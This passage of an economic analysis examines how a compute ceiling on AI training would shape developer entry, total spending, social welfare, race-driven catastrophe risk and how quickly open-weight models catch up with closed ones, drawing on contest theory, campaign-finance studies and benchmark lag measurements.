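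States like this would not necessarily add to total spending. With a fixed prize and a run that costs $22 million, up to 23 contestants can enter without losing money. If ten states enter regardless of profit, only 13 firms can join them without losing money, and total spending is still $9.7 billion. Spending exceeds the prize only if more than 23 states enter. Thirty states would spend $12.7 billion, and no firm could profitably compete with them.

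The value of independence could depend on the number of contestants. A state that can choose among 20 foreign suppliers has less to fear from any one of them than a state that has only two. But if a state fears what a rival state would do with a model at the ceiling, each new entrant may give it another reason to build its own.

### When too few developers can afford to enter

Free entry assumes that anyone who expects a profit can raise the money and hire the staff. That may be roughly true for a prize of $10 billion, but the real prize is probably much larger. At an entry cost of $560 million, a fixed prize of $100 billion would support 178 contestants, whereas probably no more than about nine developers will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026.

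The number of developers able to pay would then determine n. If that number follows the power law N = C × (pK + F)⁻ᵃ and all of them enter, total spending is

N × (pK + F) = C × (pK + F)¹⁻ᵃ.

When the exponent a is 1, total spending does not depend on the price of compute, because the increase in the number of contestants exactly offsets the fall in cost per contestant. When a is less than 1, the total falls with the price. For example, nine developers paying $560 million each spend $5.0 billion. If the entry cost falls to $422 million, the total remains $5.0 billion if a is 1, but falls to $4.4 billion if a is 0.5. Both totals are far below a prize of $100 billion, so the contestants keep large profits.

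Contestants might not keep their large expected profits for long. These calculations treat F as a fixed entry cost, but a developer can also spend more on research to improve its chances. Contestants who expect large profits have the money and the motive to do so. Total spending could then approach the value of the prize even though no one else can enter.

### Spending limits in politics

Research on campaign finance offers some evidence on whether limits attract newcomers. Ujhelyi (2008), in *Campaign Finance Regulation with Competing Interest Groups*, modeled two interest groups that offer a politician contributions in exchange for favorable policies. Each group must first pay a fixed cost, similar to F, to organize, for example by hiring staff and recruiting members. Without a contribution limit, a poorer group may not organize because a richer one would outbid it. A limit improves the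 poorer group's prospects and can make organizing worthwhile.

In some cases, a limit leads both groups to lobby on an issue that neither had lobbied on before. They pay to organize, their efforts offset each other, and the politician chooses the same policy as before. Under a compute ceiling, two rival developers or states could likewise each pay for F and a training run, yet end up in the same relative position as if neither had entered.

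Ujhelyi gives examples of groups that gained ground under limits. In Missouri, labor unions contributed 23 percent as much as businesses in 2000 and 58 percent as much in 2002, after the state introduced limits. Michigan, which had limits, received about twice as much in environmental contributions in 2004 as Illinois, which had none, although total contributions were much lower in Michigan. After the federal reforms of the early 1970s, contributions from political action committees with no tie to a company or union rose from 16 percent of the corporate committees' total in 1974 to 39 percent in 1982.

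Ujhelyi warns that the interpretation of such examples "remains speculative" without systematic evidence. In Missouri, for example, labor's contributions fell from $1.54 million to $1.30 million, and its relative position improved only because business contributions fell by two thirds. That is evidence of a more equal contest but not of entry. His model also differs from a race to train AI models, because a group pays the politician only for the policy the politician chooses, while a developer pays for its training run whatever the result.

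*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) provides much better evidence on entry. In 2015, after a large corruption scandal, Brazil's Congress limited spending by candidates for mayor to R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70 percent of the most that any candidate in the municipality had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. Because the law adjusted the two kinds of limit for inflation over different periods, the limit for the 2016 election was about R$108,000 in municipalities where the highest spending in 2012 had been just under R$142,857, and about R$134,000 where it had been just over.

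Of the 18 characteristics that Avis and colleagues checked, only population differed noticeably between municipalities just below and just above that point. Nobody could have chosen a side in advance, because the law came three years after the spending that determined the limits. Differences between the two groups in 2016 were therefore probably due to the limits.

The stricter limit increased the number of candidates per municipality by 0.26, or about 9 percent of the average of 2.9. The average candidate was also 40 percent less wealthy. The newcomers attracted support, since votes were spread more evenly across candidates. Incumbents' re-election rates were 11 percentage points lower. In the journal version, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) confirm the direction of these effects but find no significant short-run improvement in local education or health.

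Avis and colleagues estimate that total spending was about 4 percent higher under the looser limit, which is not statistically different from zero. The average candidate spent about 10 percent more, but there were fewer candidates. Free entry with a fixed prize would predict little change in the total, and a mayor's office is such a prize because each municipality has only one, however many people run. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. It also omits informal spending, such as vote buying, which candidates do not report.

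To explain the results, Avis and colleagues built a lottery contest in which candidates differ in how well they turn money into votes and how easily they raise it. A stricter limit always brings in more candidates in this model, as they prove in the online appendix to *Money and Politics*. Total spending can rise or fall. They then used the model to estimate how much newcomers contribute to the incumbents' losses:

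| Change in the spending limit | Fall in the average incumbent's vote share | Part due to new candidates |
|---|---|---|
| From R$100,000 to R$50,000 | 6 percentage points | about half |
| From R$100,000 to R$25,000 | 14 percentage points | 57% |

At a fixed compute ceiling, the cost of the largest permitted run would halve in about two years and fall to a quarter in about four. If AI developers resembled Brazilian candidates, the leader would lose ground at first mainly because it could no longer outspend its existing rivals, and later mainly because new developers entered.

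Mayoral elections with spending limits are only partly comparable to AI development under a compute ceiling. In most municipalities the limit was too high to affect anyone, so the estimates probably understate the effect of a binding limit. But a candidate for mayor can run a serious campaign for the price of a car, while an AI developer needs hundreds of millions of dollars and rare expertise before its final run. A 9 percent increase in candidates after a modest change in the limit is therefore weak evidence of how many developers would respond to a similar change in the cost of a run. It does suggest that people who had stayed out will enter when the front-runner can spend less.

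Avis and colleagues cite an earlier study of spending limits in Canadian federal elections, in which Milligan and Rekkas similarly found that higher limits were associated with fewer candidates and more spending by incumbents. That study is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it compares places whose limits may have differed for reasons related to the elections themselves.

### Entry in the laboratory

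In theory, free entry also leaves contestants earning no more than they could elsewhere. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, tested this by letting participants choose between a contest and an outside option. As the theory predicts, more people entered and total spending rose when the prize was larger. But entrants earned more than the outside option paid when the prize was large, and less when it was small.

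So when the prize was large, entry and spending did not use up all the gains from competing. As chips get cheaper, the prize grows relative to the cost of a run at the ceiling. If developers behaved like these participants, total spending would fall somewhat short of V when chips are cheap and exceed what the contest is worth when they are expensive. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, by contrast, groups of nine spent almost three times the prize, perhaps partly because they had no paid alternative to the contest.

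In *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, participants also entered less often when the outside option paid more. For a company that owns chips, the outside option is to rent them out or use them to serve customers. A chip shortage makes both more profitable, so high rental prices discourage entry even by companies that would not have to rent chips themselves.

The same experiment varied whether entrants learned how many rivals they had before choosing their investments. In theory this should not affect total investment, and it did not when the outside option was low. Secrecy about who is preparing a run might therefore affect average spending less than expected. But a laboratory participant can decide to enter in a few seconds and at little cost. A developer has to commit to staff and chips long before its final run, and has already spent most of F by the time it learns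 how many rivals it has.

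## Whether the added spending is wasted

With free entry and a fixed prize, developers together spend almost as much as the prize is worth, however cheap a run at the ceiling becomes. Economists who study contests usually count such spending as waste. That is reasonable for lobbying for a license, because more lobbying does not create more licenses. But a training run produces a model even if the developer loses the race, so how much of the spending is wasted depends on what another model is worth when similar ones already exist.

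### More attempts at the same ceiling

Two developers that use the same amount of compute will not get equally good models, because results also depend on data, design and training settings. Nobody can fully predict which choices will work. Suppose each result at the ceiling is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best result is then expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the average with two draws, 1.54 with ten, and 2.25 with 50. The best model therefore tends to improve as more developers try, even with a ceiling on each run.

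Real developers are not independent, since they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Let ρ be the correlation between any two developers' results. Each result then has a part common to all developers, which accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, which accounts for the rest. The common part moves every result up or down together, so it does not help the best one stand out. Only the individual part does, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the total. The expected gain shrinks by the same factor:

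| Number of developers | Independent results | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

When the prize was $10 billion and other entry costs, F, were $400 million, the field grew from 17 to 23 developers as the cost of a run fell to $22 million. If developers' results are independent, the six newcomers raise the expected best result by about 0.14 standard deviations. Assuming, only to give a sense of scale, that one standard deviation is worth as much as doubling the training compute, this gain is equivalent to raising the ceiling by 10 percent, or by 5 percent if the results have a correlation of 0.75. The newcomers spend $2.5 billion. Making each run 10 percent larger would cost the original 17 developers only about $37 million in total, but the ceiling prohibits it.

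An existing developer could also spend the money on repeated runs. At $22 million per run, it could train 20 models for $840 million including F, about what two developers would pay to train one each. If the results of its runs had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, its best model would be expected to lie 0.59 standard deviations above the average, slightly better than the best from two independent developers. A newcomer therefore needs quite different methods to add more than repeated runs would for the same money.

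Whether an improvement in the best model is a benefit depends on the purpose of the ceiling. If lawmakers chose K to limit the capability of the most powerful model, each new entrant slightly weakens that limit.

### Evidence from software contests

The calculation assumes that developers try equally hard no matter how many rivals they have. But a contestant in a larger field is less likely to win, and so may try less hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions.

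Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their programs. TopCoder divided the several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. All rooms in a division got the same problems, but some had 15 contestants and others 20, partly because some registrants did not show up. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem pairs.

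| Effect of one more contestant, in points | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not statistically different from zero) |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding five contestants lowered the average room score of 283 by about 8 percent. The best score hardly changed, because the extra attempts roughly made up for the weaker effort.

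In the programming contests, problems from one field usually had a standard solution. Of the 264 programs submitted for a puzzle about stacking playing cards, 82 percent were correct. A basketball problem that combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics was much harder, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Additional contestants improved the best score only on problems that combined fields, where it was unclear which approach would work. Training a leading model is probably more like those problems, since developers spend several times as much on experiments as on the final run.

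*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that highly skilled contestants may try harder in a larger field because they expect a stronger best rival, correcting an earlier theory in which everyone makes less effort. The TopCoder data show no sign of this. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points per additional contestant, about twice the fall in the average, though Boudreau and colleagues caution that the scoring system may be responsible.

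The contests measured mental effort over 75 minutes, not decisions to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Under a compute ceiling, every developer trains at K regardless of the number of rivals, as long as a run at the ceiling is profitable, so any loss of effort would affect research and data rather than the size of the run.

### Duplicated work and customers taken from rivals

Most of a newcomer's money goes to staff, data and experiments, and much of this work duplicates what others have done. If developers keep their results secret, each may repeat the others' failed experiments. Publishing would prevent some of this duplication, but it would also lead developers to adopt the same methods, which raises ρ and makes their attempts less varied.

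A newcomer may also get many of its customers from existing developers. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show why this can attract too many firms when each must pay a set-up cost. They measure the combined gain to buyers and firms. For a small change in the number of firms,

gain from one more firm = its profit − (price − unit cost) × sales lost by existing firms.

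An entrant considers only its own profit. If the price is above the cost of serving one more customer and the entrant takes sales from existing firms, entry can be profitable for the newcomer but reduce the combined gain to firms and customers. In Cournot's model with straight-line demand, seven firms enter when three would be best, 13 when five would be best, and 26 when eight would be best. The resulting losses are 7.8, 5.2 and 3.8 percent, respectively, of the gains the market could provide if set-up costs were zero and prices equaled unit costs.

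The same method can be applied to the earlier example of a shrinking prize, in which a single developer would earn $10 billion. When a run costs $160 million and F is $400 million, seven developers enter, but three would give the largest combined gain:

| Billions of dollars | Three developers, run at $160 million | Seven developers, run at $160 million | Eight developers, run at $22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
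| Buyers' gain | 11.3 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| Developers' earnings before entry costs | 7.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Entry costs, including the run | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Combined gain | 17.1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

Buyers are $4.1 billion better off with seven developers than with three, because they pay lower prices and buy more. But $3.1 billion of this comes out of developers' earnings. The remaining $0.9 billion is less than the $2.2 billion the four additional developers pay to enter, though someone who cares only about buyers would still prefer seven developers.

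In this example, cheaper hardware leads an eighth developer to enter. It pays $422 million to do so and adds only $66 million, before that cost, to the combined gain of buyers and developers. After all costs, the combined gain still rises by $0.6 billion, because the other seven developers save almost $1 billion on their own training runs.

Mankiw and Whinston also prove that the loss from excess entry disappears as set-up costs approach zero, if prices approach unit costs as the number of firms grows. Under a training-compute ceiling, cheaper chips would not bring set-up costs to zero, because developers would still have to pay the non-compute cost F. In this example, even if compute were free, nine developers would enter when four would be best, and the loss would be $1.4 billion.

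There can also be too few entrants. A developer whose model is unusually good at medical questions, for instance, may benefit its customers by more than it can charge them. Mankiw and Whinston show that this value of variety can outweigh the effect of taking customers from rivals. Their proof also assumes identical firms, and Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero's *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* gives an example in which too few firms enter once firms differ. Too few may also enter if price competition would be intense enough to keep a second developer out. Buyers then face a monopoly, and the loss can approach a quarter of the possible gains.

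Entry is more wasteful in a race for a fixed prize. The closest case in Mankiw and Whinston is a market where all firms charge the monopoly price, so another firm changes neither the price nor total sales. One firm would be enough, but others enter until set-up costs have used up the monopoly profit. In a race for a decisive lead, a newcomer also takes part of the others' chance of winning. Its spending benefits others only if it makes the best model better or available sooner, and a faster race is not clearly a benefit if the technology is dangerous.

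### The number of teams and the risk of disaster

These gains and losses cover only buyers and developers, but an accident with a powerful model could also harm everyone else. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 16 percent with 17 developers and 21 percent with 23. Competition may also raise each developer's risk above 1 percent, because a developer under pressure may take fewer precautions.

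*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's enmity is how much it dislikes a rival's success, from 0, when it does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

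The effect of more teams depends on μ and on what the teams know. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the whole difference between the lowest and highest possible capability. If μ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
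|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

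In this model, a compute ceiling could increase the danger by making leading developers more similar in capability, which corresponds to a lower μ, and cheaper hardware could increase it by raising n. But each additional team adds less danger than the one before. If teams know nothing about capabilities and μ is 1, the probability of disaster is 94 percent with 17 teams and 96 percent with 23. These figures are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI decides everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster, and they do not estimate μ or enmity from data.

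A more detailed recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), also links more competitors to greater risk. Each AI lab chooses how much of its compute to use for research that makes models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so adding labs raises risk only by making each one race harder. Labs race harder because each has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates.

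| Number of labs | Share of compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the other two probabilities are also illustrations. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises when the field goes from one lab to five.

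In the main version of Gan's model, risk stops rising once there are four labs, because by then they have no more compute to move into research. That version therefore gives no reason to expect more danger from 23 developers than from 17, though the version with a fixed danger per lab might. The labs in the model also have steadily growing compute and no limit on the size of any run. A ceiling would prevent them from using all of that compute for larger runs, but they could still race by running experiments.

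Both models assume people take more risks under competitive pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with participants who chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. Their choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. The risk fell on the participants themselves, so the experiment does not show how readily people would endanger others to catch up. If developers respond the same way, a ceiling could make the race safer by keeping rivals from falling far behind in compute. But newcomers with older methods would start behind even at equal compute, and cheaper hardware would bring in more of them.

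## How open-weight models catch up

Open-weight developers are among those that start behind the leader. How quickly they catch up affects all their competitors, because anyone can run their models without paying for the training. The distance between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, whose developer keeps its parameters private, is partly a compute gap and partly a know-how gap, which covers algorithms, data and the later stages of training. A training-compute ceiling directly limits only the compute gap.

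### The lag from compute alone

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency. A developer whose methods are twice as good gets as much from 10²⁵ FLOP as another gets from 2 × 10²⁵. Take a follower that knows the leader's methods and lacks only the compute. If its effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by gᵗ after t years. The follower matches the leader's existing model when gᵗ equals the original ratio of their compute, so

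lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(g).

Suppose the leader used ten times as much compute as the follower, algorithms improve threefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. With a constant budget, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.47 a year. The lag is ln(10) / ln(4.47), or about 1.5 years. Cheaper hardware alone would take 5.8 years to close the same gap, so most of the catching up comes from algorithms.

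| Leader's compute advantage | Algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold | 5.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 30-fold | 3.4 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |

A follower with a growing budget catches up sooner. If its training compute grows fivefold a year, as it does for leading models, it closes a tenfold gap in about ten months.

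The table covers the full range of Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress. In these estimates, the compute needed for a given result halves every 5 to 14 months, and a threefold reduction a year is near the middle. The estimates date from May 2025, only eight months after the first reasoning models, and developers have since learned a great deal about the later stages of training.

The models of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, suggest that followers have recently improved faster. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 133. DeepSeek-V3.2, released 11 months later, was trained with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 146. The score rose by 13 points with only 27 percent more compute, while the best score of any developer was rising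 by 14 points a year, helped by fivefold growth in compute.

If fivefold compute and threefold better algorithms together explain those 14 points a year, DeepSeek's better methods had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. This is a rough figure for one developer, and it includes the one-time gain from adding reasoning. DeepSeek could also learn from what the leaders had already done. Threefold remains a reasonable rate for the formula, but it may be too low for a follower that can copy the leaders.

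Under a common ceiling, the leader's compute stops at K. Once open-weight developers can pay pK, the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the compute part of the lag disappears.

### What remains at equal compute

If the follower's methods are d years old and both developers train at K, the follower's new model performs like the one the leader could have trained d years ago. The lag is therefore d years, however fast algorithms improve.

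Before the follower reaches the ceiling, both gaps matter. With R for the leader's compute advantage, a for the yearly improvement in algorithms and h for the yearly improvement in price-performance,

lag = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln a + ln h).

For a tenfold compute gap and methods that are six months old, this gives a lag of 1.9 years. At the ceiling, the lag falls to six months. The follower can no longer make up for its older methods by buying more compute as chips get cheaper, because the ceiling applies to it too.

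The remaining lag closes only if the leader stops finding improvements that work within K. The leader's model then stops getting better, and six months later the follower has learned the last of its methods and the two models are equally good. Until then, the follower learns of each improvement six months late, so the lag persists even though both have the same compute.

Under a ceiling, however, the same delay could mean a smaller capability gap. If compute and algorithms contribute in the proportions used above, algorithms alone would raise the best ECI score by about 6 points a year instead of 14. A six-month lead would then be 3 points instead of 7, unless the leader sped up its research.

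### Measured lags

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), between January 2023 and October 2025. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

For each day in the 2026 period, the institute took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the samples.

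This test is lenient, since a model can pass it even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The 8-point difference in scores also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8.

Several other estimates measure hacking ability, which governments watch closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier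 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months in a study with 291 tasks, according to The Decoder.

The choice of benchmarks can change the measured lag between open-weight and closed models by half a year. CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On a set that CAISI had fixed in advance, which included unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

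DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a well-known mathematics test, compared with 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks, and warns that its estimate of how long open-weight models lag may therefore be too short.

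Estimates for a single model also differ. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and at least four groups compared it with earlier closed models. CAISI (2026) assessed its overall and hacking abilities separately. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used benchmarks for agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

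| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

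In AISI's tests, the lag was longer on the 32-step network attack than on short tasks. A model may fail the long attack because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI also considers this result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The evidence is mixed on whether hacking skills take longer to copy than other skills. Barry's estimate of the lag is longer than Epoch AI's general one, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than overall.

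It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that open-weight models caught up about twice as fast in each new one. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. But they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. If GPT-5.2 is used in place of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. AISI's estimates have fallen since 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate has risen by a month.

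These measurements can only include jumps that an open-weight model has already matched. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest gains in hacking ability it has recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that the earlier lag does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match these gains.

The measurements also leave out the time between when leading developers finish training a model and when they release it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The release date matters to customers, but a state worried about a rival's lead should count from the end of training.

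### Why followers need less time than their compute suggests

The compute formula predicts much longer lags than these. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, used 5.8 × 10²⁴. At the rates used above, a follower with a constant budget would need about 1.6 years to make up this elevenfold gap. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores 148 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high to explain such a short lag.

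Open-weight developers catch up partly by copying the leaders. Training on the output of a better model, known as distillation, lets a follower gain some of the benefit of the leader's compute without performing the same operations. Cloutier and colleagues also describe how developers work out what a leader has done and repeat it. Growing budgets help too, and some open-weight developers may use their compute more efficiently than the leaders do.

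Open-weight models lag by only about four to eight months, so a ceiling cannot shorten the lag by a year and a half. It is hard to say how much of the lag comes from having less compute. If open-weight developers already make up for most of their disadvantage by copying, equal compute would shorten the lag only a little. But if lack of compute still holds them back, the lag could nearly disappear once they could afford a training run at the ceiling.

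GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve with later training. Z.ai released it in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and kept the same base model, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. Z.ai reported that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

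This is weak evidence about know-how alone, because Z.ai reported the score itself and also used more compute for the later training. Under a ceiling that covers all stages of training, a developer could lawfully make such an upgrade only if it had saved part of K when training the base model.

### What one release does to the contest

When a developer publishes a model trained at the ceiling, others can use it without paying pK + F. They still need chips to run it, but not a research team or training cluster. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

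Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use than closed ones. At developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two.

A closed developer can then charge only for what its model does better than the free one. A simple way to value a lead is

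prize = monthly profit from the lead × lag in months.

Suppose a lead brings in $500 million a month until a free model matches it. A 12-month lead is worth $6 billion, and a four-month lead $2 billion. With other entry costs of $400 million, as in the earlier examples, free entry gives these numbers of contestants:

| Lag | Prize | Contestants, run at $160 million | Contestants, run at $22 million |
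|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $9 billion | 16 | 21 |
| 12 months | $6 billion | 10 | 14 |
| 6 months | $3 billion | 5 | 7 |
| 4 months | $2 billion | 3 | 4 |
| 2 months | $1 billion | 1 | 2 |

Cheaper hardware lets more developers enter, but it can also deter entry by helping open-weight models catch up sooner. If the cost of a run falls from $160 million to $22 million and the lag stays at 12 months, the number of entrants grows from 10 to 14. If the lag also falls to six months, because open-weight developers can afford to train at the ceiling too, the number shrinks to seven. Total spending falls from $5.6 billion to $3.0 billion. Developers that stay out can still offer products based on the free model.

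The formula gives the value of one generation of models. A leader that releases a better model before the free one arrives keeps earning, but it has to pay for that model too. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025.

A developer can also keep profiting after a free model catches up with its own on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since May 2025, even though open-weight models were only months behind.

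A release could also deter some states that would otherwise enter at an expected loss to gain independence from foreign suppliers. An open-weight model provides some of that independence because, as AISI points out, users can run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it. A state that accepts such a model no longer has to train its own just to have one it controls, but it still depends on someone else to release the next one.

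How far others may improve a published model depends on how the law counts compute. If the count includes all the compute used to train the base model, nobody may fine-tune a model that has already used K. If the count restarts with each developer, one could publish a model trained with K and another could train it further with another K. The resulting model would have used 2K, which would defeat the purpose of the ceiling.

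### Who would publish at the ceiling

Many people think followers publish their weights to win users, while leaders keep theirs closed because they have more to lose. Epoch AI's data on releases in 2025 and 2026 broadly support this view. The table gives ECI scores in parentheses where available.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Claude Opus 4.7 (156) |
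| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (141) | GPT-5.5 (158) |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro (157) |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark (155) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (146) | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (152) | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (147) | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146) | – |

All the open-weight models with a score were behind the best American closed models of spring 2026. Meta had long been the best-known American publisher of open weights, but when it had a model close to the frontier, Muse Spark, it offered it only as a service. This fits the idea that developers close their models when they have something valuable to sell.

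Leading developers also release open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scores 9 points higher, so the free model was unlikely to take many of OpenAI's best customers. Some followers also keep models closed. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus, although it scores lower than Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. A developer's expected earnings from a model probably explain these choices better than the model's rank does.

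A ceiling could change those expected earnings in either direction. A follower that reaches K has a better product than before, which gives it a reason to do as Meta did. But if ten others have also reached K, price competition may leave it with little profit to protect. It would then lose little by publishing its model, and might attract users to its other products. A chip maker such as Nvidia gains if free models lead people to buy more chips.

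Kimi K3 is some evidence that a developer will release the weights of a model even if it rivals the leading developers' models. By the time AISI tested GLM-5.2, Moonshot had announced that it would release K3's weights at the end of July.

A larger field also makes at least one release more likely, even if most developers keep their models closed. If each of n developers publishes with an independent probability q, the chance that at least one does is

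1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 10 percent, the chance that at least one developer releases its weights is 27 percent for three developers, 83 percent for 17 and 91 percent for 23. With 23 developers, q would have to fall to about 1.4 percent to keep that chance at 27 percent. One release is enough, and nobody can take it back once others have copied the weights.

The developers' decisions are not fully independent, because the same laws and security worries affect many of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety tests with outside security partners. Concern has grown since then. In October, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described GLM-5.3 turning published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the updates. A serious incident could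 lead several governments to restrict releases at once, lowering q for many developers together.

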